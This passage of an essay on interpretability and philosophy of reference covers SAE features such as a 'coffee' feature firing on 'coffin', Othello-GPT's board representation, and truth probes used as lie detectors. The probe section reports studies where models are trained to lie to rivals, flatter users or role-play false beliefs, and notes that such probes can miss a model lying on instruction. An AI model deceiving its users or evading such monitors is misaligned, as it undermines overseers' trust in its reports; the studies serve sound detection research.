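$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer to question $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the earlier probability, $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the judges choose whichever answer contains more truth, internal states that help the model give true answers will survive because they help, and whether they help depends on the facts.

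The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected to this argument in 2024. Grindrod thinks it would be odd if something as minor as the later training determined whether a model's states are about anything, since pre-trained models are already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is and whether its states are about anything are separate questions. Simple animals have states that represent things, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success.

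The frog example raises a more serious difficulty. Selection in frogs depended on getting food, whatever it looked like, but preference training selects for approval, whether or not the answer is true. Its formula includes the judges' choices but no term for truth, so if every judge believes a falsehood, training rewards it as if it were true. A feature's function might therefore be to track what people accept rather than what is true. This worry is weaker where developers check answers against something other than opinion, for example by running a program the model has written.

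The second argument is that pre-training alone may be enough. People can describe one state of affairs in a vast number of ways, so a model that tracks the state of affairs needs to store much less than one that memorises the descriptions. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on written lists of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, yet up to 99.99% of its predicted moves were legal. They then retrained it with a quarter of the possible games left out. Tested on ordinary games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

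Nanda and colleagues later trained a probe that read from the model's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to match. The directions that the probe reads formed because they helped the model predict legal moves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these directions have the function of carrying information about the board.

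The conclusion is limited to a few domains, because Othello has exact rules and most text does not. Othello also differs in that a list of moves completely determines the board, so tracking the board is also a way of summarising the text. The text of a newspaper article doesn't determine the facts it reports, because the article can be wrong.

### Matching the world or matching the text

Some philosophers think representations work more like maps than like smoke, which indicates fire. A map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places in the city. This match is called a *structural correspondence*. Yetman briefly mentions it as a second way of carrying information, besides causally produced correlations, and Williams examines whether it could connect language models to the world.

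Researchers have found many such correspondences. For example, the activations that models produce for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" resemble one another in a pattern that modestly matches how similar the colours look. But correspondences are easy to find, even where nothing is being represented. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain would still not represent the asteroids. Williams therefore adds two requirements. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. Structural correspondence can thus replace correlation in an account of representation, but the account still needs function to determine what counts as success.

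Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on the first requirement. They found that adding a particular vector at certain layers tended to make the model give a country's capital, such as "Warsaw" for "Poland" and "Beijing" for "China". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model's answer depended on a relation between activations.

For the second requirement, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks which task the model has depends on how it was trained. Pre-training rewards probable text whether or not it is true, while training on human preferences selects against some answers because of what they mean.

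Even a model whose task is to predict text might track the real capitals. To imitate someone bad at geography, it could start from the right answer and then change it. Williams proposes an experiment to test this in cases where the facts and the statistics of text probably differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers would adjust the activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more.

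In the closest experiment so far, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) pushed a model's activations for a city away from its true latitude and longitude, and the model became worse at naming the country. They did not run the matching test with word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although their models had only been pre-trained and, on Williams's account, had the task of giving probable answers. It is therefore still unclear whether such models represent places or patterns of words about places.

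### Two conditions for representing a concept

Researchers looking for human concepts in a network need a test they can carry out. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation.** The part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role.** Removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

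Freiesleben applied these conditions to claims that single units in image classifiers stand for concepts such as "airplane". Much of the evidence came from *network dissection*, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They took images in which people had outlined objects, materials and colours, and compared the region $A$ where a unit was most active with the region $C$ that people had outlined:

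$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

This "intersection over union" is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept if it scored above 0.04, and their best examples reached only about 0.3. For two regions of equal size, a score of 0.04 means about 8% of each region lies inside the other, and 0.3 means about 46%. Freiesleben's complaint therefore applies much more strongly to the threshold than to the best examples. In the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold, and about three quarters of the concepts matched no unit.

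The units did little better on the second condition. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced the network's performance on a class of images by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. As many as 37 units matched "airplane", and Freiesleben thinks that removing all of them would probably do little harm. This is less certain than the measured results because, as Yetman points out, networks often have several parts that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If some airplane units are removed, the others might take over, so removing all 37 might still do a great deal of harm.

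These results are about single units in image classifiers from 2017 to 2019. They don't show that SAE features fail too, but Freiesleben's two conditions apply to SAE features just as well.

### What steering adds

The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on both conditions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide the evidence for it into *sensitivity* (it responds to the bridge in many languages and in pictures), *specificity* (only the bridge produces its strongest activity) and *causal efficacy* (raising its activity changes what the model writes). For example, when the steered model was asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it named the bridge.

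Templeton and colleagues also steered the model with other features. Yetman says that when asked for the most interesting science, the model answered "physics" without steering and "neuroscience" when they held a feature for brain sciences at a high value. According to Yetman, the other features they tried, including one for transit infrastructure, had similar effects on related topics. The transit feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges, and even wormholes.

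Beckmann and Queloz think such features amount to a basic kind of conceptual understanding, because each one connects many different descriptions of the same thing. They add that a model learns to distinguish two kinds of input only if the distinction helps it produce better output, which is close to saying that the feature has a function. For example, a model would never learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so never improved its predictions.

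A concept can also be applied incorrectly, but tests of sensitivity, specificity and causal efficacy can't identify an incorrect response. The first two describe what a feature responds to, and the third describes what it does. For example, the transit feature's response to wormholes is a mistake if the feature's function is to track things that engineers build. But if its function is to prepare the model for words about getting from one place to another, the response is correct and the feature's label is too narrow. To decide whether the response is a mistake, we need to know which of the feature's effects explains why training kept it.

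Steering gives limited evidence of what the model uses a feature for. Templeton and colleagues raised the bridge feature far above any value it normally takes, so the later layers were never trained to handle such activity. Similarly, stimulating a nerve with an electrode shows what the nerve is connected to but not everything it is for. Removing the feature, or changing it within its normal range, gives better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses it.

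### Features without a job, and what interventions can show

Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on small models of artificial languages, including one of correctly nested brackets and one with a simple English grammar. The rules of these languages are known exactly, so researchers can check what a feature corresponds to. Many SAE features were easy to interpret, but features that correlated with a property of the input did not always affect the model's computation. Under the functional test, a feature with no effect doesn't refer to the property, even if a label predicts its activity well. Menon and Krueger argue that training should reward SAEs for finding features that have effects, and they made a first attempt at such a method.

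A feature can also have a consistent function without referring to one fixed thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes some features as "pointer-like" because their function stays the same across contexts while the information they carry changes. A hypothetical example is a feature that makes the model repeat the most recent name. Like a pronoun, it would refer to Anna in one passage and Boris in another, so it would be a mistake to ask which person it refers to in general.

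Even a clear effect leaves several readings open. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about features by the evidence they need, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces refusal |
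| Changing the activations changes refusal | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new attacks |
| On one particular prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Some argue that automatic labels and interventions cannot determine exactly what a feature means. For example, a feature might carry both the sentiment of a text and its topic. If the two always change together in the data, researchers can't tell which of them the feature tracks, and an intervention on the feature will change both.

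Yetman is more optimistic, because researchers can rerun a model on the same input with one thing changed. This shows what a given change to the activations would have done, but not whether it altered only one concept, which is what worries Joshi and colleagues. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed a partial check. After altering the information a feature carries about sentiment, researchers would test whether a probe for topic still gives the same answers. If it does, the intervention probably didn't affect the information about topic. But researchers can only test for rival properties they have thought of, and a feature may have others.

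### Proxies for concepts

A feature that passes all these tests might still be only a stand-in for the human concept. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) calls part of a network a *functional concept proxy* for a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all of those tasks, but not in some task outside the set. Boge thinks networks have such proxies rather than concepts, because human concepts connect to many other meaningful ideas and can acquire new connections.

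The main example comes from Bau and colleagues, who found units that matched trees in an image-generating network. As they switched off more of these units, the network drew fewer trees. Boge compares this to Alzheimer's disease, in which patients who lose a concept tend to fail on the same item across tasks such as naming, sorting and defining. The units therefore serve some of the functions of a concept, but showing that they are only proxies takes a further step.

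For that step Boge uses the network's mistakes. Some of its images contained vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn to associate beds with violet smudges, so Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels and had no concept of a bed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bau and colleagues improved the images by switching off the units that caused the defects. Their result suggests those units were faulty, but we can learn little from it about what the units for beds were doing.

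The functional test can't distinguish a proxy from a concept on the original tasks, because by definition the two play the same role there, so researchers have to test the model on new tasks. Success on those tasks never rules out a proxy, since the feature might fail on the next one. Failure isn't conclusive either. Yetman gives the example of Maha, a driver who has an accurate map but doesn't reach the school because roadworks block every route. Similarly, a model could have a good feature and fail because another part of it goes wrong. To attribute the failure to the feature, researchers would need to show that it was inactive or that later layers couldn't use it for the new task.

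A proxy can also refer to the same thing as the concept. Suppose a coffee feature helps a model write recipes and take café orders, but plays no part when someone asks why coffee keeps people awake. By Boge's definition it is a proxy, because it lacks the connection to caffeine that most people's concept of coffee has. A child who has never heard of caffeine also lacks that connection, but can still refer to coffee when asking for the cup on the table.

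## When a label fits only some of the time: error, mixed reference or another concept

Fodor's disjunction problem arises whenever a feature is active on one kind of thing, $X$, and sometimes on another kind, $Y$. The feature may refer to $X$, in which case its activations on $Y$ are errors, or it may refer to "$X$ or $Y$", in which case all of these activations are correct. Often $X$ and $Y$ also share some less obvious property, and the feature may refer to whatever has that property.

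### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a real case of this kind in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They tested whether the results of Templeton and colleagues would hold up on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can inspect. They used a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, and another language model, o4-mini, wrote the labels.

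The researchers' best example was a feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it was active on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "ristretto" or "crema". It also responded to coffee words in German and Japanese translations. When the researchers raised the feature's activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they lowered it, the model stopped mentioning coffee in a sentence that clearly called for it. Even this feature was active on part of the non-word "covfefe", so it responds to some strings of letters as well as to the topic.

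A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". Ronge and colleagues trace both responses to the token "coff". The word "coffee" is a separate token, and the feature did not respond to it in the café paragraph. The label is therefore wrong, because the feature can miss mentions of coffee and respond to words unrelated to it.

They then lowered the feature and gave the model the sentence "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". Without steering, the model continued with "coffin". With steering, it continued with "casket". The three readings of the feature lead us to expect different results:

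| What the feature refers to | Expected result of lowering it in the funeral sentence |
|---|---|
| Coffee, with errors on coffins | The model still writes "coffin" |
| Coffee or coffins | The model avoids the subject of coffins, so "casket" becomes less likely too |
| Words that begin with "coff" | The model avoids "coffin" but can still write "casket" |

The result fits the third reading, that the feature represents another concept. The model changed the word but kept the meaning, since "casket" is another name for a coffin. The feature seems to track certain words quite accurately rather than misrepresent coffins, so the error is in the label.

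The evidence is still weak, because it comes from one sentence and from steering at a high strength. A comparison with a random direction of the same length would strengthen it. Raising the feature gave a result that fits both the label and the third reading. At moderate to high strengths, the model said that its favorite drink was coffee and described how it liked to drink it. We would expect this under either reading, because coffee is the only common drink whose name begins with "coff". At the highest strength, the text broke down into repetitions of "Coffe".

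Testing a feature on only one sentence can make its label seem more accurate than it is. One feature in layer 18 had the label "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". Raising it changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, as the label implies. But the feature was also active on words such as "morsel" and "morals", and when the researchers raised it after "My day starts", the model wrote about the morning and a morning routine and never mentioned Morocco.

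A third feature has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on the word "exposure" in any context, including photography. When the researchers lowered it, a sentence about camera settings that change the "exposure" of an image became one about the way a picture looks. Again the model kept the meaning but dropped the word. However, lowering the feature also removed advice about protective glasses from a passage on chemistry experiments, although that advice did not contain the word "exposure". Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several human concepts, has a bad label or responded badly to steering.

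These examples show that a label can pass the usual checks and still be wrong, but not how common such labels are. The researchers chose the examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample.

### An invented test with numbers

The layer-29 feature responds to a token. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that a feature responds to the letters "coff" wherever they occur, and that researchers test it on 1,000 texts. All the numbers are invented.

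| Texts | Number | Feature active on |
|---|---|---|
| About coffee, containing "coff" | 100 | 90 |
| About coffee, without "coff" (espresso, latte) | 100 | 5 |
| About coffins | 50 | 45 |
| About other things | 750 | 0 |

Two measures tell us how well a reading fits. *Precision* is the share of the active texts that the reading covers, and *recall* is the share of the texts it covers on which the feature is active:

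$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active and covered}}{\text{active}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active and covered}}{\text{covered}}$$

The feature is active on 140 texts. It is active on 95 of the 200 texts about coffee and on 135 of the 150 texts that contain the letters "coff".

| Reading | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 68% | 47.5% |
| Coffee or coffins | 100% | 56% |
| The letters "coff" | 96% | 90% |

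If the researchers had tested only the first group and the 750 texts about other things, "coffee" and "coff" would both have had a precision of 100% and a recall of 90%. The 150 texts in the middle rows distinguish the two readings because only one reading fits each text.

If we judged by precision alone, we would choose "coffee or coffins", and we could raise its score further by adding exceptions. A reading that listed the 140 active texts would score 100% on both measures, but we couldn't use it to predict whether the feature would be active on a new text. So a reading should also fit texts we didn't use to choose it.

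Good scores still don't settle what the feature refers to. A fire alarm that usually goes off because of burnt toast is still a fire alarm, since people installed it to detect fires. To decide whether the feature's response to coffins is a mistake of this kind, we can ask whether the response helps the model. Let $L(x)$ be the model's prediction error on a text $x$, and $L_{\text{without}}(x)$ its error when researchers remove the feature:

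$$\Delta(x) = L_{\text{without}}(x) - L(x)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive on average over the coffin texts, the model predicts them better with the feature than without it, and it makes little sense to call the response an error. If $\Delta$ is negative, the feature makes the predictions worse, as it would if later layers treated its activity as a sign of coffee. A value near zero doesn't settle whether the response is an error. This test is an inference from teleosemantics. Ronge and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$, but the funeral sentence suggests that it would be positive for their feature, which seems to help the model write "coffin" where it belongs.

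### Words that refer on some occasions only

So far we have assumed that a feature refers to the same thing every time it is active. Philip Kitcher dropped the corresponding assumption for words to account for "dephlogisticated air", Priestley's name for oxygen. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described what the gas in his vessel did to a candle, but to nothing when he used the phrase to mean air with its phlogiston removed.

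Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, explains how a word's reference can vary between uses. Each use goes back to an *initiating event*, in which someone was in contact with a thing or intended to refer to whatever fits a description. The word's *reference potential* is the set of all such events that can lie behind its uses. Scientific words often have several, because chemists can make the same substance in different ways and researchers in different fields pick it out by whichever way suits them. They assume that all these ways lead to the same thing, but they may be wrong.

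Kitcher adds that scientists want to refer to what others refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify, and that these aims can conflict. Which aim takes priority varies with the occasion. To find out what someone referred to, we look for the hypothesis that best explains why they said what they did. Priestley's contact with the gas best explains his report about the candle, while a description best explains his theoretical remarks.

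Christina McLeish objected in 2005 that no rule can sort Priestley's uses in this way. We can't sort them by what Priestley had in mind, because he believed that the gas in the vessel was air without phlogiston, and it takes a modern chemist to separate the thought of that gas from the thought of air without phlogiston. Sorting them by what was in the vessel brings back the *qua* problem, since the vessel contained oxygen, a gas and something that helps candles burn. A third rule would go by what Priestley would have said if someone had explained modern chemistry to him. McLeish doubts that there is an answer to this, and sees no reason why the answer would determine what he was referring to at the time. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, likewise complains that Kitcher selects the beliefs that fix reference in hindsight, when the scientists themselves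 made no such selection.

Hartry Field had suggested in 1973 that a word can refer partly to one thing and partly to another. His example was "mass" in Newton's physics. Einstein's theory has two quantities that the word could stand for. One is rest mass, $m_0$, which is the same for every observer. The other is relativistic mass, which grows with speed:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the body and $c$ the speed of light. Newton's physics implies that mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. It also implies that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. For a planet moving as fast as the Earth does around the Sun, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no measurements that could distinguish them. Field concluded that "mass" partly referred to each. On his view, a sentence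 containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both.

Partial reference fits "mass" better than "dephlogisticated air", which could refer only to oxygen or to nothing. McLeish later developed the idea, but Thorsteinsson argues that McLeish's version gives scientific realists a "deeply confused" account of meaning, and prefers to build on Kitcher's.

### Whether a feature's reference could vary

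Applying these accounts to features is again an inference. A feature's activity on one passage corresponds to one use of a word. Features have no aims or beliefs, but later layers may use the same activity differently in different passages, which could make the feature's reference vary.

Raising the Morocco feature produced a country in one sentence and a time of day in another. A single reading, "words containing 'mor'", covers both results, so we have no reason to say that the feature's reference varies. The exposure feature is a better candidate for mixed reference, because its activity may help the model write about danger in a chemistry lesson and about light in a photography lesson.

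An SAE feature always adds the same direction to the activations, in varying amounts. If later layers use it differently in the two lessons, the rest of the activations must account for the difference. The feature could still refer to different things in each lesson, just as the word "here" refers to different places depending on where someone says it, but we can't identify the referent from the feature alone. Field's view would suit a case in which two candidate referents explained the feature's effects equally well everywhere, even after researchers had looked for passages that distinguish them.

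Researchers can remove a feature from one passage after another and sort its activity by the effects. For instance, they could put the passages where removing it makes warnings less likely in one group, and those where removing it makes camera terms less likely in another. No similar test is possible for Priestley, since nobody can explain modern chemistry to him and record his reply.

This answers McLeish's doubt about whether such facts exist, but it doesn't explain why they should determine reference. Someone who accepts the functional test can say they do because later layers use the feature to track different things in the two groups of passages. But someone who thinks reference depends on what formed the feature in training can accept every result and still deny that the two groups have different referents. So intervention results provide a rule for sorting cases only when combined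 with a theory of reference.

### Do truth probes track truth?

The same problem matters more when the label is "truth". In 2023, several groups successfully trained probes on models' activations to separate well-known true statements from false ones. Others soon used such probes to look for lies. But a typical true statement in the probes' training data, such as "Paris is in France", is also one that people often write, that nearly everyone believes, and that a model following its developers' wishes will assert. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that these probes probably capture an overlap between what people widely accept and what is objectively true.

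Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false answers above true ones scores 0.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced a real version of the tie between "coffee" and "coff". A model learned a secret value, 0 or 1, from its instructions. Its task was to report the value truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the task requires are always the same, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. A probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either. With rivals the two are always opposite, so the probe's two scores must add up to one:

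$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train the model Gemma-2-9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on the ally conversations then scored 0.006 for truth on the rival conversations, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, but it had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a stored copy of the value from the instructions. Its score therefore shows only that information about the truth was still in the activations.

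In a second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both scored perfectly on ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A perfect score on data that two readings fit equally well doesn't show which reading is right.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the properties that published probes confuse with truth. They had models play characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a phlogiston chemist. They then gave probes both true and false answers under the same character's instructions, so that the instructions couldn't give the answer away. In three further tests they set truth against one other property at a time:

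- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the conversation reward false answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one.
- **Character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood but has no instruction to voice it.
- **Compliance.** The false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives "[11]" or "(13)".

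These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| How researchers trained the probe | Same character | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of fact in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
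| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with truth set against compliance and likelihood in training | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Truth and compliance are exact opposites in the last column's test, so a score of 0.032 for truth is a score of 0.968 for compliance. This suggests that several "truth" probes divide answers differently from the human concept, and a monitor built on them could miss a model that lies because someone told it to. But two of the older probes passed the likelihood test perfectly, so they can't simply be tracking what the model is likely to say next.

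The new probe does well partly because its designers knew which properties to separate. There are probably other properties that need separating. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character.

A probe might fail because the model has no general representation of truth, or because the probe's training data didn't lead it to that representation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and did well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user has asked the model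 to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the request. But a single probe trained on all of these kinds together did well on every one.

So Llama 3.3 70B contains directions that separate true from false across all these cases. But when Ying and colleagues steered the model, directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly worse. By the functional test, this is evidence against calling the general direction the model's representation of truth, because the model may not use it.

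*Believe It or Not* (2025) bears on whether probes track what people commonly say or believe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 invented documents that treated a falsehood as fact, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Afterwards, the model's activations for such claims often resembled those for facts it had learned. This doesn't prove that the probes fail to track truth, because a person with a false belief also takes a falsehood to be true. On the four-way division, it could be misrepresentation, where a direction represents truth but is wrong about these claims because the model was misinformed. Even after the same kind of training, activations for blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable from those for learned facts, so the activations can't depend only on how often the documents repeat a claim.

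*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used falsehoods that people once believed, such as the claim that the ether carries light, which a model playing Darwin should accept. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Falsehoods that the characters would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths they would also have accepted. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05.

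If the probe tracked whatever the character would say, the ether would have scored about as high as the truths. But it doesn't seem to track present-day truth alone either, because role-play lowered scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

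Some errors may come from the form of the probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with two outcomes has to label a statement true or false even if the model has no information about it. A third outcome, "neither", would keep such cases from counting as evidence about what the model represents as true.

Truth probes also differ from the coffee feature because their labels are part of the training data. If those labels fit truth and compliance equally well, researchers need better data and a new probe, whereas they can fix a mislabeled SAE feature by replacing only the label.

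### The order in which to run the tests

These cases suggest that researchers should look for other interpretations of a feature before they steer with it, because steering on a badly chosen sentence can support a wrong label, as it did with Morocco.

1. **Check that the feature is selective and that the model uses it.** Ronge and colleagues found a feature with a label about climate change that was active on more than 96% of all tokens. If a feature responds to almost everything, or removing it changes nothing, reference failure is the first verdict to consider.
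2. **List the rival readings.** For a feature in a language model, the list should include spelling, topic, neighbouring words and broader or narrower categories. For a truth probe, it should include likelihood, compliance and the beliefs of whoever the model is playing.
3. **Test inputs on which the readings disagree.** These are texts like those about espresso and coffins. If the original label fits them almost perfectly, shared reference becomes likely. If a rival fits much better, a different division does.
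4. **Remove the feature where it seems to be wrong.** If the model then predicts those texts better, the verdict is misrepresentation. If it predicts them worse, the response was useful and the label should change.
5. **Repeat the removal in different contexts.** Only if the effects differ from one context to another, and no single reading covers them, is there a case for varying or partial reference.
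6. **Try the surviving reading on new kinds of text.** Following Rivat's rule about range, the label should then name the kinds of text on which it has held up. A probe that has passed only on short factual questions is a probe for truth in short factual answers.

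## Features that divide the world differently and still get it right

*Structural realists* think that many abandoned theories were wrong about what exists but right about how things are related. The philosopher John Worrall revived this view in 1989, with Fresnel's theory of light as the main example. Fresnel worked out how strongly a glass surface reflects light. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface,

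$$\frac{R}{I} = -\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

where $I$ and $R$ are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected waves, and $i$ and $r$ are the angles of the light outside and inside the glass, measured from the perpendicular. Fresnel reached this formula by thinking about vibrations in the ether. The same formula follows from the theory of the electromagnetic field, so physicists could drop the ether and keep the formula.

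### What survived of phlogiston

James Ladyman makes a similar case for phlogiston. The theory correctly sorted reactions into two opposite kinds. Priestley grouped hydrogen with charcoal, as something that reverses calcination, so he expected it to turn calx into metal. That grouping is right whether or not hydrogen and charcoal pass phlogiston to the calx.

Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, gives this idea a more exact form. Suppose an old theory succeeded in some domain and a later theory succeeded there too. Schurz argues that, under certain natural conditions, the old theory contains expressions that were responsible for its success and that correspond, within that domain, to expressions of the new one. For phlogiston, the corresponding expressions are names of processes:

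| Phlogiston chemistry | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|
| A substance gives up phlogiston (dephlogistication) | It gives electrons to a partner (oxidation) |
| A substance takes in phlogiston (phlogistication) | It accepts electrons from a partner (reduction) |

We can check the mapping on lead calx heated with charcoal:

$$2\,\text{PbO} + \text{C} \rightarrow 2\,\text{Pb} + \text{CO}_2$$

A phlogiston chemist would say the charcoal gives phlogiston to the calx. In modern electron accounting, the carbon atom gives up four electrons and the two lead atoms accept two each. The direction of transfer is the same in both accounts. But the table has no row for "phlogiston", because the mapping translates whole processes and not the substance that supposedly took part in them.

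One objection is that this describes the part of the theory that survived, not what the chemists were referring to. Priestley meant that a substance entered the calx, and he had no concept of an electron. If phlogiston doesn't exist, then strictly speaking nothing has ever absorbed it. The mapping also relies on hindsight.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem, which also affects descriptions of features by their conceptual role. A pattern of relations alone fits almost any collection with enough members, because we can always define relations among the members that produce the pattern. Schurz's mapping avoids this problem by relying on more than structure, since it concerns particular reactions that chemists can carry out.

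The first objection is weaker against features, though Ladyman and Schurz do not draw this inference. Unlike the word "phlogiston", a feature has no false description attached that could stop it from referring. Newman's problem remains, because researchers can also match a network to a human scheme if they allow themselves enough freedom in how they do it.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to make legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone, is the best-known example of a network that divides the world differently from the obvious human way. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

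In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) searched the model's activations for the Othello board as a person would describe it, with each square black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only weigh and add activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Its error on the random network was still about 25%, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain the low error. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

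A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the categories instead of the type of probe. They asked whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

| Categories | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Guess the commonest state of the square at that move | 61.8% |
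| Black, white, empty | Linear probe | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear probe | 99.6% |

They then tested whether the model uses these directions. In each of 1,000 positions, they changed one square by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every layer, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, because the model was still choosing moves for the old board. Flipping a disc from one player to the other reduced the average to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the more elaborate method from the first study. Erasing a disc instead reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

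The new categories suit the game better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that Othello has the same rules for both colours, so a player only needs to know which discs are whose to find a legal move. Some of the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in the list, attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others attend only to the opponent's.

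In the four-way classification, this case counts as a different division. The feature for "mine" on a given square accurately tracks a real property of the position that the words "black" and "white" don't single out, so it is not a faulty feature for black. It would look like a perfect feature for black if tested only when Black was about to move, and like a perfect feature for white if tested only on White's turns.

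### Adding on a circle

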